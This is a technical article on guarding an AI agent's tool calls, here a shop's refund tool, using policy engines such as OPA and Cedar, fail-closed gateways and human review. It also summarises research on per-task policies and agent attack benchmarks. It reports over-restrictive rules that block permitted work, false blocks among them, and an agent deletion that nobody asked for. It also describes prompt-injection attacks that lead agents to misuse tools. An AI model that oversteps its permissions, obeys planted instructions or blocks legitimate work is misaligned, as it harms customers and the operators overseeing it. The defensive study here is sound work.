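As the shop words its rules, the $90 refund falls under both the rule that approves small refunds and the one that rejects refunds above the balance. In the module, only `over_balance` matches, because `auto_limit` also requires the amount to fit within the balance. Even without that requirement, `over_balance` would decide the result, because OPA tries it first in the `else` chain. If the shop had written separate rules for `decision` and left the balance out of the one for small refunds, OPA would have returned an error, because `decision` can have only one value at a time. OPA's documentation gives the example of a user who belongs to two groups, one entitled to 32 GB of memory and the other to 4 GB. An error is safer than an arbitrary choice, but it may not appear until a request triggers the conflict.

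The documentation also advises using `else` sparingly because it ties rules together, which matters once several teams edit a policy. Instead, each rule can add its objections to a set named `deny` or `escalate`, and one final rule can rank the results, with any denial first, then any escalation, then approval. The fraud team could then add a denial without finding the right place in another team's `else` chain.

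Agentao has a longer order of precedence:

1. It denies calls that a fixed safety check classes as unsafe.
2. In read-only mode, it denies any tool not marked as read-only.
3. It applies the denials set for the current run.
4. It goes through the host's rules and returns the outcome of the first match.
5. It does the same with the rules of the current permission mode.
6. If nothing has matched, it returns PROMPT for a tool that requires confirmation and ALLOW for any other.

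The engine checks the run's denials early so that a broader approval can't override them. The order of the host's own rules can still cause mistakes. If a rule that allows issue_refund comes before one that denies refunds beyond the balance, the $500 refund passes. Jin and colleagues write that malformed calls, unknown tools and cases of ambiguous authority fail closed, but at the final step a registered tool that no rule mentions will run unless its developer marked it as requiring confirmation. A shop that moves money should prefer a policy whose final rule denies any call the earlier rules didn't match.

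### Default deny and missing facts

The `default` rule in the refund module supplies that last line. It covers calls from another agent, calls to another tool and refunds of zero dollars, so the shop doesn't have to list them.

The `auto_limit` and `needs_review` branches repeat the comparison with `remaining` so that the policy refuses a refund when the billing system returns no balance. In that case `remaining` is undefined, so no branch matches and the default refuses the call. If only `over_balance`, the earlier branch that catches excessive refunds, made the comparison, OPA would move on to the next branch and approve a $60 refund on a charge that may have nothing left.

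A missing fact disables every rule that depends on it, including denials. A policy should therefore require positive evidence that a call is acceptable before approving it, rather than rely on denials to catch unacceptable calls. A missing limit has a milder effect in this module because the `auto_limit` branch can't match, so every refund within the balance goes to a person.

A denial can fail because of its error message. In an example from OPA's documentation, two rules reject a user and include the username in their messages. When the username is missing, the rule that builds its message with `sprintf` returns nothing, even though the rejection doesn't depend on the username. The rule that uses string interpolation still rejects the user and prints `<undefined>` in place of the name.

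Errors in built-in functions have the same effect by default. If the shop denied refunds on charges older than 90 days, an unreadable date would keep that rule from applying. OPA's `strict-builtin-errors` query parameter makes such an error stop the evaluation, so the gateway can refuse the call.

Mismatched data types can also cause silent approvals, because Rego treats every number as less than any string. If an administrator stores the limit as the string `"10000"`, a refund of $470 counts as within the limit. The `is_number` check on the limit prevents this, and the refund goes to a person.

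### When the policy engine gives no answer

OPA may be down, slow or overloaded, and it may return an error where the gateway expects a verdict. Microsoft's draft specification for MCP gateways has one rule for all such cases, which is that every component must deny on error. In code, this means that the gateway forwards a call only on an explicit "allow":

```python
def enforce(raw_request):
    try:
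        call = parse_strictly(raw_request)
        facts = add_verified_facts(call)       # includes the billing lookup
        reply = ask_opa(facts, timeout=0.5)    # raises on any HTTP error
        verdict = reply["result"]["verdict"]
    except Exception:
        return refuse("The policy check failed")

    if verdict == "allow":
        return forward(call)
    if verdict == "escalate":
        return hold_for_review(call)
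    return refuse("The policy denied this call")
```

The last line also refuses any call whose verdict the gateway doesn't recognise, such as "Allow" with a capital letter after somebody has edited the policy. Testing for "deny" and forwarding everything else would have let that call through. When a rule is undefined, OPA returns a response without `result`, which raises an exception here, so the gateway refuses that call too.

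If the gateway fails closed, refunds stop whenever the policy engine is down. The shop can make this rarer by running a copy of OPA next to each gateway, and the gateway can safely retry a query that timed out because the query changes nothing. For a tool that only reads public information, such as the shop's opening hours, an operator might reasonably allow calls without a policy check during an outage. The operator should set that exception for the particular tool, because a general "continue on error" setting would also apply to refunds.

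### Parsing the arguments before comparing them

The rules compare numbers, but the gateway receives text that a model wrote. The same amount might arrive as `120`, `"120"`, `"120.00"` or `"$120"`, and the tool may take dollars while the policy uses cents. The gateway has to convert every amount to a single format and unit, and reject any value it can't convert.

Ambiguous text is more dangerous than untidy text. Consider these arguments:

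```json
{ "charge_id": "ch_1042", "amount": 60, "amount": 500 }
```

Some JSON parsers keep the first of two values with the same name, and others keep the last. If the gateway reads 60 and the refund tool reads 500, the tool attempts a refund that OPA didn't approve. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026), a standard for messages between enforcement points and decision points, recommends that names within a JSON object be unique after the parser has processed escape characters, because `"amou\u006et"` is another way to write `"amount"`. It also recommends keeping numbers within the precision that ordinary software can represent.

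The gateway should parse the request once, refuse duplicates, and send the tool a message rebuilt from the parsed values, so the tool receives the values that OPA evaluated. Agentao similarly converts every proposal into a standard form before checking it against the policy. This form contains an identifier, the tool's name, the decoded arguments, the tool the proposal refers to, and metadata.

The policy engine also has to resolve a file path, including any symbolic links, before checking it against a rule. For example, a rule might allow deletions only under `/tmp/`. The path `/tmp/../var/database` starts with `/tmp/` but resolves to `/var/database`, so a check of the unresolved text would wrongly allow the deletion.

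Lists can also cause logical errors. Suppose a later version of the refund tool accepts several refunds in one call. A Rego condition that checks for some refund of at most $100 is true if a single refund is small, however large the others are. The condition needs the keyword `every` to check them all. Even with `every`, it is true for an empty list. It is also true for twenty refunds of $90, so the shop should check the total as well.

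### Facts the model must not supply

Parsing establishes what the model asked for. It can't establish whether the request agrees with the shop's books, so the gateway has to collect the facts from different places:

| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| Caller | The verified access token |
| Charge, amount and currency of the refund | The model's tool call, after parsing |
| Amount paid, amount refunded and currency of the charge | The billing system |
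| Automatic limit | OPA's `data` document, which only the shop's administrators can change |

The model may propose an amount because the policy will check it. If the refund tool also had an argument called `remaining_balance`, the model would fill it in from its context, perhaps from a customer's message saying that the shop had refunded nothing so far. The rule would then compare the proposed amount with an unverified claim. An argument named `supervisor_approved` would be worse, because the model could fill in the approval itself. The security guidance for Cedar, another policy language, is to keep the data used in authorization decisions out of reach of potential attackers.

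OPA can't detect a false balance. Gazitt and colleagues state that the decision point has to accept the values it receives as correct, since the enforcement point is already responsible for carrying out the decision. The gateway's code for looking up facts therefore deserves as much review as the rules.

The balance should also be current. Loading every charge into the `data` document once an hour would avoid a lookup for each refund, but OPA would then miss any refund made since the last load. Even a current balance can change before the refund executes, so the payment service still needs its own refund limit.

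The model chooses the charge ID, so the balance can also be correct but belong to the wrong customer. For example, `ch_1042` might be a valid charge with $480 left on somebody else's card. To catch this, the gateway must get the customer's identity from the login session, and the policy must check that the charge belongs to that customer. The module above omits this check for brevity, but a real one should include it.

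### Cedar and relationship-based authorization

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, is more restrictive than OPA. A request contains a principal, an action, a resource and a context, and the answer is Allow or Deny. Each policy is either `permit` or `forbid`. According to Cedar's documentation, the answer is Deny if any `forbid` policy matches, Allow if only `permit` policies match, and Deny if nothing matches. Cedar's developers have proved that the order of the policies does not affect the answer, according to the AWS Security Blog.

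Conflicts are therefore simpler to handle than in Rego. The fraud team can add a `forbid` anywhere, and no `permit` will override it. But Cedar has no verdict for escalation. One way to obtain it is to define two actions, one for issuing a refund and one for proposing it to a person:

```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
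  context.amount_cents <= context.remaining_cents &&
  context.amount_cents <= 10000
};

permit (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"propose_refund",
  resource
) when {
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.amount_cents <= context.remaining_cents
};
```

The gateway queries Cedar about `issue_refund` first and, after a Deny, about `propose_refund`. The $60 refund gets Allow on the first query. The $120 refund gets Deny and then Allow, so the gateway holds it for a person. The $500 refund gets Deny twice. Escalating whenever no policy matches would be simpler, because Cedar lists the policies that determined its answer and that list would be empty, but it would also send the reviewer calls to unknown tools and calls from unauthorised agents.

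Cedar skips a policy that produces an error. Its designers decided against denying the request instead, because one faulty policy added to a hundred working ones could block an entire application. Skipping a `permit` is harmless because it grants nothing, but skipping a `forbid` may allow a harmful call that no other policy blocks. Cedar lists the failed policies in its response, so a gateway for refunds should refuse the call whenever a `forbid` is among them.

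Developers can prevent most of these errors by writing a schema that describes the expected data. Cedar's validator checks policies against the schema and reports misspelled attributes, mismatched types and optional values that a policy uses without checking that they exist. Policies that pass don't produce runtime errors on requests that follow the schema. Cedar's developers have also written a formal model of it in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and automatically test the production engine against that model. These measures help establish that Cedar evaluates policies correctly, but they can't detect a mistake in the intended rule, such as a policy that contains $1,000 where the shop meant $100.

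Cedar policies can't read files or use the network, so the application has to supply every fact they use. Rego has a function for HTTP requests and can return results of any form, but this flexibility brings the pitfalls with undefined values described above. Either language would work for the refund policy. I expect Rego to suit an organization that wants one of three verdicts and the reasons for it in a single result, and Cedar to suit one where many people write policies. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* applies Cedar to agents' tool calls in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents that gives policies the tool's parameters through the context.

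Relationship-based authorization uses stored connections between people and things to decide access. Manning's *The building blocks of policy* mentions a company that manages document sharing through a graph of relationships. In the shop, such a graph could record that a customer owns an account and that charge `ch_1042` belongs to the account. The system grants access if it finds a permitted path from the customer to the charge. Expressing ownership as a list of rules would be awkward with millions of charges. A graph is less suited to a $100 limit, so a shop could use the graph for ownership and OPA or Cedar for amounts. Cedar can also handle some relationships itself, since its policies can test whether a principal belongs to a group.

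### What AuthZEN standardises

OPA and Cedar expect differently shaped requests, so a gateway written for one needs new code to query the other. The Authorization API 1.0 addresses this. It comes from AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, and became final in January 2026. The standard defines the messages between the enforcement point and the decision point, and leaves the policy language and the storage of data to each product. The $120 refund could look like this:

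```json
{
  "subject": { "type": "agent", "id": "support-agent" },
  "action": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "properties": { "amount_cents": 12000, "currency": "USD" }
  },
  "resource": {
    "type": "charge",
    "id": "ch_1042",
    "properties": {
      "currency": "USD",
      "captured_cents": 48000,
      "refunded_cents": 0
    }
  }
}
```

An optional `context` holds further facts, such as the time. The response contains `decision`, which is true or false, and may add its own `context` with reasons or instructions.

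A denial arrives with HTTP status 200 because the decision point processed the request successfully. A gateway that treated status 200 as approval would therefore forward every denied call. Status 401 means that the gateway failed to authenticate to the decision point, not that the refund was denied.

The standard also lets a gateway request several decisions at once. For example, a tool that copies a file needs permission to read the source and to write to the destination. The gateway can request all the decisions or have the decision point stop at the first denial. A third setting stops at the first approval, which would be a mistake for the copying tool because it needs both permissions. If an error occurs in evaluating one of the decisions, that decision counts as a denial.

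Because the decision can only be true or false, escalation needs a convention. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced a draft of one in June, the Access Request and Approval Profile. In its example, an agent tries to pay a vendor more than a set threshold. The policy engine indicates that the payment needs approval, a manager approves it through the company's usual process, and the engine evaluates the policy again before the payment proceeds. In the draft, the engine's first response has `decision` set to false and an `access_request` object in its context.

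Using false for "not yet" is a sound choice because a gateway that doesn't support the draft will refuse the payment. If the policy engine instead returned true with an instruction to get approval first, an older gateway could ignore the instruction and pay, since the standard allows but doesn't require a gateway to reject a response whose context it doesn't understand. The second evaluation is useful for refunds too, because the balance may have fallen while the request waited.

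The COAZ drafts specify how a gateway turns an MCP tool call into an AuthZEN request. *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) lets a tool's author declare the mapping, for example that the argument `charge_id` identifies the resource. The user's identity must come from the access token, so the model can't choose it. Newer drafts, announced on 31 July in *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), add a default mapping for each MCP method.

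The February draft's mappings can use data from the tool call and the token, but neither contains the remaining balance, which the shop's strictest rule depends on. A gateway that follows the mapping alone would send OPA a request without the balance, so the gateway or the decision point would have to get it from the billing system.

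## Can rules depend on earlier calls, and how well do they work in tests?

Suppose the support agent refunds $60 of charge ch_1042 and a few minutes later proposes another $60 refund on the same charge. The policy approves both because each is below the $100 limit and well within the remaining balance. The shop has then refunded $120 without review, although a single request for $120 would have gone to a person. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to evade the rule. For example, a customer may report a broken lamp and then notice that the shade is broken too.

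The limit should apply to a running total, with the policy adding each new amount to the agent's earlier refunds on the charge. The first request then brings the total to $60 and passes, and the second brings it to $120, so the policy escalates it. The Rego policy already receives the refunded amount with each query but uses it only to work out the balance, so the fix takes one more comparison. But the gateway has to keep the history itself to enforce a rule about what the agent has read.

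### Policies over paths

Kaptein and colleagues call the sequence of steps an agent has taken its path, and define a policy as a function that judges the next step in light of that path:

```
π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

A is the agent, P is the path so far, s* is the proposed step and Σ is a record shared by all agents. The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy. The $100 rule depends only on A and s*, while the running total also depends on P. If several agents can refund the same charge, each agent's path contains only its own refunds, so the total has to come from Σ.

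Most of the policies in the paper return only 0 or 1. One exception scores an external message by the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, so if that data is level 2 on a scale of 4, the message scores 0.5. If another policy returns 0.2 for the same message, the combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.2) = 0.6. This is the chance of at least one violation only if the two violations are independent, which is doubtful when both policies concern the same data.

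Instead of rereading the whole path before every call, a gateway can keep a few values for each task and update them after each step, such as the highest sensitivity so far or whether a person has given approval. The decisions will be the same as long as these values contain everything the rules need. A stored total of $60 is enough to check the $100 limit, but a rule added later about refunds in the past hour would also need the time of each refund.

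Kaptein and colleagues also note that an engine that blocks every task prevents all violations but completes no tasks. Tests of such rules therefore have to measure completed tasks as well as prevented violations.

### How Sapien follows a task through an automaton

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a policy engine from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst that implements rules over paths. Before the agent starts each task, a language model writes a new policy using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so instructions planted in an email or a web page can't reach that model.

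The policy is a regular expression, a pattern of the kind programmers use to search text, but made of tool calls instead of letters. A dot means "then", and an asterisk means "any number of times". An `@` sign saves a call's arguments and result under a name, and if the call repeats, the name refers to a list. In this notation, a limit on the total refunded could look as follows (the sketch assumes that the list `refunds` starts out empty):

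```
get_charge(charge_id="ch_1042")@charge .
(issue_refund(charge_id="ch_1042",
              amount=PREDICATE(within_total))@refunds)*

def within_total(amount):
    earlier = sum(r.args["amount"] for r in refunds)
    return amount > 0 and earlier + amount <= 100
```

Sapien compiles the expression into an automaton, a set of states connected by permitted calls. Before each call, the enforcer looks for a connection out of the current state whose conditions hold. After a permitted call returns, the enforcer moves to the next state and saves the result.

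| Proposed call | State before the call | Check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $60 | Start | No refund leads out of this state | Deny |
| Read the charge | Start | The charge ID matches | Allow, and move to "charge read" |
| Refund $60 | Charge read | 0 + 60 ≤ 100 | Allow, and add $60 to the list |
| Refund $60 | Charge read | 60 + 60 > 100 | Deny, and leave the list as it was |
| Refund $40 | Charge read | 60 + 40 ≤ 100 | Allow, and add $40 to the list |

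Sometimes a call fits the policy in two ways. In an example from the paper, the user wants the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, in either order. Each job begins with a search of the inbox, and a search alone doesn't show which job it serves, so the enforcer keeps both interpretations. When the agent forwards a message, that message is Acme's invoice under only one interpretation, so the enforcer discards the other.

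Some requests leave the details to a document, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list". For these, the policy contains a gap, which the policy-writing model fills after the agent has fetched the document. Ordinary code can't check some other conditions, such as whether an email summarises a file faithfully. A second model can check these instead, and its answer can block a call but can't permit one that the rest of the policy forbids.

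Sapien has two drawbacks for the shop. It returns a denial to the agent instead of escalating the call, so the shop would need a separate approval step. Each policy also covers only one task, so a customer who starts a new conversation the next day gets a new policy with an empty list and could receive another $100. Looking up the total in the billing system avoids this second problem.

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien on two benchmarks with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. AgentDojo has 97 short tasks in simulated workspace, Slack, travel and banking accounts. Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools, and they ran only Gemini 3.8 Flash on the full set because of the cost. They compared Sapien with an agent that had no policy and an agent with a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task.

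To test security, the researchers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would reach the attacker's goal. This is a harsher test than planting instructions and seeing whether the model ignores them. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, and the tool list ruled out 83–87%. On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks and the tool list 32%. The gap is wider there because the attacks, which the researchers wrote themselves, misuse tools that the task needs, and a tool list can't allow a tool for one use and block it for another. Most of the attacks that remained possible worked through content, such as a false sentence in a file the agent was supposed to write.

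Sapien reduced task completion only slightly. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On Toolathlon, the success rate was within 4% of the unprotected agent's. The paper doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, but the runs without attackers give some idea of how often blocks are mistaken. Across 388 such runs on AgentDojo, Sapien blocked 54 calls, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a blocked call failed. In one case, the policy expected "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database listed "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of blocks within one retry. Writing the policy also takes time, and an average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it.

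### Hand-written gates, and why a refusal can help the agent finish

A business with stable rules doesn't need a model to write new ones for every request. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four checks by hand for the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. A second model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools that change a database. The tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. Each check, or gate, is a short Python function that reads the proposed call and the database and then allows or rejects the call, with a reason for the agent.

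With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each. Fifteen more attempts per task with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent could be expected to pass five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers treat that result as suggestive because they didn't repeat it.

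Refusing calls helps an agent complete tasks in τ²-bench because the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the policy doesn't allow anyone to cancel. Without a gate, the agent may cancel it, and the tool reports success even though the database is now wrong. No error prompts the agent to reconsider, and nothing it tells the customer afterwards restores the booking. If a gate refuses the call, the booking remains, and the agent can explain the policy or offer something that it permits. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed without gates, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

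The rest of their data fits this explanation. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose by five percentage points, which could be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation. Agents with the gate passed this task in all 16 attempts, while agents without the gate passed at most once in 16. In a retail test where the tools already enforced the rules themselves, gates brought no gain.

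The agent doesn't always recover after a refusal. In one task, the same gate kept blocking its calls, and it failed all five attempts. The researchers didn't test a gate that refuses without explanation, so the reason given with each refusal may account for part of the gain. They also didn't test whether repeating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

The gates differed greatly in accuracy. A false block here is a rejected change that the benchmark's reference solution makes.

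| Gate | What it rejects | Calls rejected | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a booking that isn't eligible | 161 | 0 |
| Read before write | Changing a record the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage | Removing bags, or charging wrongly for them | 42 | 40 |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

In total, 60 of the 302 rejections were false blocks, or about one in five. The baggage gate was wrong nearly every time, but task success still rose greatly overall. An operator who looked only at task success would not have noticed the problem, so false blocks need to be counted separately for each rule. In a test that removed gates one at a time from a slightly larger set, success fell when the cancellation gate was removed and rose when any other gate was removed.

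### Rules compiled from a written policy

Most companies have their rules in a document, and somebody has to turn its sentences into code. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, automate that step. Their compiler works in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, using a fixed vocabulary of conditions. It does this five times, and a proposed rule needs a majority.
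3. Ordinary code checks whether each proposed rule can work with the available tools, and repairs or rejects those that can't.
4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

The third pass is necessary because rules from a model can sound right and still be unusable. The model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two login tools, so no conversation could proceed. Another rule required the customer's approval just to check a flight's status. Of 79 proposals for the airline policy, 29 had structural faults like these, and the compiler kept 10 rules after merging duplicates. In a separate run with all checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

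A rule can also run correctly but mean the wrong thing. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, and the compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues catch such reversals by replaying old conversations, recorded without any rules, and counting how many calls in successful runs the new rule would have blocked. The reversed payment rule would have blocked 47 of 49 calls. The shop could run the same test on its past refunds before enforcing a new limit.

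Once compiled, the rules need no model to evaluate them. They rely on facts from tool results and from the customer's own messages, never on the agent's claims. The main test used τ²-bench with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, as the agent:

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes executed | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
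| Tasks passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Violations were counted using a separate set of hand-written rules, since NOMOS would naturally score well against its own. The violation rates without a gate depend on whether a customer's single "yes" may cover several announced changes, which is disputed. If it may, those rates fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, still far above the rates with NOMOS. For a single attempt, the differences in tasks passed could be due to chance. On the airline tasks, however, the gated agent passed two, three or four attempts in a row significantly more often.

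Yu and colleagues also enforced two other rule sets on the airline tasks. Sixteen hand-written rules gave a success rate of 42.8%, and rules compiled by a larger commercial model gave 46.4%, compared with 47.6% for NOMOS. Only the difference between NOMOS and the hand-written rules was statistically significant. Having a model judge every change worked about as well as NOMOS, but made the average conversation 74% longer than with the compiled rules.

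A test with another agent model, Llama 3.3 70B, casts some doubt on how far the airline gains would carry over to other work. Success rose from 22.8% to 46.8% (117 of 250 runs), but the agent executed only 28 changes across all 250 runs, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing in the database. Evidently many of these airline tasks end correctly when the agent declines the customer's request, which favours a restrictive gate. A shop that owes most of its customers the refunds they request would probably see results closer to the retail ones.

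False blocks were harder to count because the hand-written rules used for comparison shared one of NOMOS's errors. When the researchers replayed the airline conversations, the hand-written rules matched all 228 of NOMOS's refusals, an apparent precision of 100%. A closer review of the 43 refusals in successful runs, with another model as judge, found at least four false ones. Both NOMOS's compiled rules and the hand-written ones refused to let basic economy passengers change to a better cabin while keeping their flights, although the airline's policy permits this.

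On AgentDojo, NOMOS reduced the attack success rate in the banking tasks from 46.5% to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 79.2% to 70.8%. In the Slack tasks, attack success fell from 70.5% to zero and task completion from 90.5% to 14.3%. The main rule blocks actions involving a person, address or account that the user didn't name. Much ordinary work requires such actions, for example paying a bill whose account number appears only on the bill.

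### A model that only extracts facts

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from the Southern University of Science and Technology in China, is an attempt to avoid such losses by basing rules on more facts. A language model helps check calls, but only by choosing from fixed answers on a form. For a payment, one entry might record whether the account number came from the user or from an email. Ordinary code then compares the form with the rules. Some rules limit the tools and resources for the user's task, some apply to every task, and some require a further condition when the facts are uncertain.

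GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds from tool descriptions, normal tasks and known attacks. In each round, a solver (a program that searches for values that satisfy logical conditions) looked for a combination of facts that would let a call break one of the stated security requirements. People reviewed the final rules. The solver's guarantee doesn't cover whether the facts on the form are true. If the model records an attacker's account number as the user's, the rules may approve the payment.

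The researchers built the rules from half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested them on the other half, with Qwen3.6-flash, MiniMax-M2.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and GPT-4o mini as agents. On AgentDojo, ActGov stopped every attack, while 3–7% succeeded without a defence. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. There, ActGov reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 4–11% to at most 0.7%.

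The paper's summary makes ActGov's advantage over four earlier defences look more one-sided than it is. On AgentDyn, ActGov completed far more tasks than any of them. Two of the four, CaMeL and ACE, completed none with any model, but the researchers had to adapt CaMeL to the benchmark, which may partly explain its score. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek, a system called Progent completed more tasks than ActGov (81.6% against 75.5%), though attacks succeeded in 0.8% of cases with Progent and in none with ActGov.

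Zhang and colleagues don't count false blocks, so the drop in completed tasks without an attack is the only sign of them. It becomes severe when the rules meet an unfamiliar benchmark, as these results with DeepSeek show:

| Rules in force | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDojo attacks succeeding | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
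| ActGov, built on the same benchmark | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| ActGov, built on the other benchmark | 22.4% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Rules need to be judged on task completion as well as attack success. In the last row, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only a tenth of its tasks. Such an agent is of little use, and operators would probably switch the rules off.

### What a good score can leave out

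*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests rules that judge both single calls and combinations, such as reading private data and then using the network. The researchers implemented the rules in a logic language, as ordinary Python code and as instructions to a language model. All three versions decided 20 of 20 scenarios correctly. The researchers note that they designed this small set of scenarios together with the rules, so the result confirms that the implementations match the specification but gives little evidence of coverage in a real deployment.

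The shop should still test this with two $60 refunds on one charge, and the test should fail if anybody breaks the running total. But rules soon make errors on harder decisions. When Ravindran and Deochake used their rules to decide which of 16 tools to admit, with the fullest evidence available, the logic version rejected two of the eight harmless tools and the Python version rejected five.

No test of this kind can find a mistake in the written policy. If the shop's document says "refunds of up to $100 go through automatically" and doesn't mention a total, a compiler can translate the sentence faithfully, and a checker based on the same sentence will count no violation when the agent pays out $60 twice. The tests also miss violations of any clause left out of the checker. NOMOS drew its candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail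 policy. Adding two missing clauses to the retail checker raised the measured violation rate with NOMOS from 3.3% to the reported 6.9%.

The choice of tasks matters as much. Reddy and colleagues found a gain of 12.4 points on all 50 airline tasks, and of 30 points on eight tasks where the violations their gates catch are common. They also consulted the benchmark's policy when writing the gates and tested them on the same tasks, so their second run with new seeds rules out luck but not overfitting to those 50 tasks. Yu and colleagues had to write their own policies for AgentDojo because the benchmark has none, and they revised the banking policy once after it had prevented too many tasks from being completed.

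The figures for all of these systems come from the people who built them. Two other teams have tested Progent, which has a model write permissions for each request, and both measured larger losses than its developers reported. According to the developers, as cited by Yu and colleagues, Progent with automatically written policies lowers task completion on AgentDojo by about 3 points. Yu and colleagues measured a loss of 16.7 points on the banking tasks with Gemma, and Zhang and colleagues measured losses between 6 and 35 points, depending on the model. The models and tasks differed, and both teams were comparing Progent with a system of their own, so neither result establishes which figure is right.

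## When should a call wait for a person?

The shop's policy escalates the $120 refund, so no money moves until a person decides. The customer has to wait, and an employee has to stop and read the request. People also read less carefully when they get many requests, so each needless escalation makes their other decisions less reliable.

### What should decide escalation

Four things matter most: whether anyone can undo the call, how large its effect is, how certain it is that the user wants it, and what a delay would cost. They fit into a rough formula. A review is worth its cost if

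```
p × c × L > r + d
```

Here p is the probability that the call is a mistake, and c is the probability that the reviewer catches a mistake. L is the loss that remains after any attempt to undo the call, r is the cost of the reviewer's time, and d is the cost of the delay. Doubt about the user's intent raises p. The formula leaves out sound calls that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

Suppose 2% of refunds are mistakes, the reviewer catches half of them, and the shop can't recover money it has paid out. A review then saves 1% of the refund on average, or $1.20 for the $120 refund and $0.60 for a $60 one. If the review and the delay together cost $1, reviews break even at $100, the shop's limit. But if the shop escalated every refund and the reviewer then caught only 15% of mistakes, reviewing the $120 refund would save only $0.36. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly treats human attention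 as a limited budget, though its results come from modelling rather than a study of reviewers.

The deletion at PocketOS should clearly have been escalated to a person. The possible loss was enormous, nobody had asked for the deletion, and the routine staging task could have waited. By contrast, an agent should block a stolen bank card at once, because the thief could spend money during any delay and the card is easy to unblock.

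Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. The practitioners based their permission decisions on similar factors, including an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, and the environment. The same deletion may need review in production but not in a disposable test copy, so a policy should take the environment as an input.

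### The $120 refund on hold

The refund waits in four steps:

1. The policy engine returns "escalate" with a reason, and the gateway stores the parsed call without forwarding it.
2. The gateway tells the agent that the refund is waiting for review, and the agent tells the customer.
3. A reviewer opens the request and approves or rejects it.
4. After an approval, the gateway evaluates the policy again with the current balance and forwards the call if it still fits. After a rejection, it returns the reviewer's reason to the agent.

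The reviewer's screen could show this:

| Item | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | issue_refund | The call |
| Arguments | $120 of charge ch_1042 | The call |
| Reason for review | Above the $100 automatic limit | The policy engine |
| Expected effect | $120 goes to the customer's card, and $360 remains refundable | The billing system |
| Justification | Part of the order arrived broken | The agent, from the customer's message |

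The screen should label the justification as a claim, because neither the gateway nor the billing system can confirm it. The reviewer may need a photo of the damage or the customer's earlier refunds. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a new problem with agent approvals, because the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it.

Many approval prompts also omit the call's expected effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. A dry run can show the reviewer the effect in advance.

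Some reviewers will want to change a call rather than reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple confirmation and a "return of control", in which a person can modify the parameters first. If the reviewer reduces the refund to $90, the gateway should treat the edited call as a new one and check it against the policy.

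A rejection needs some detail too. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the reviewer only clicks "no", the agent may propose $110 next, even though the reviewer meant that this customer should get no refund at all.

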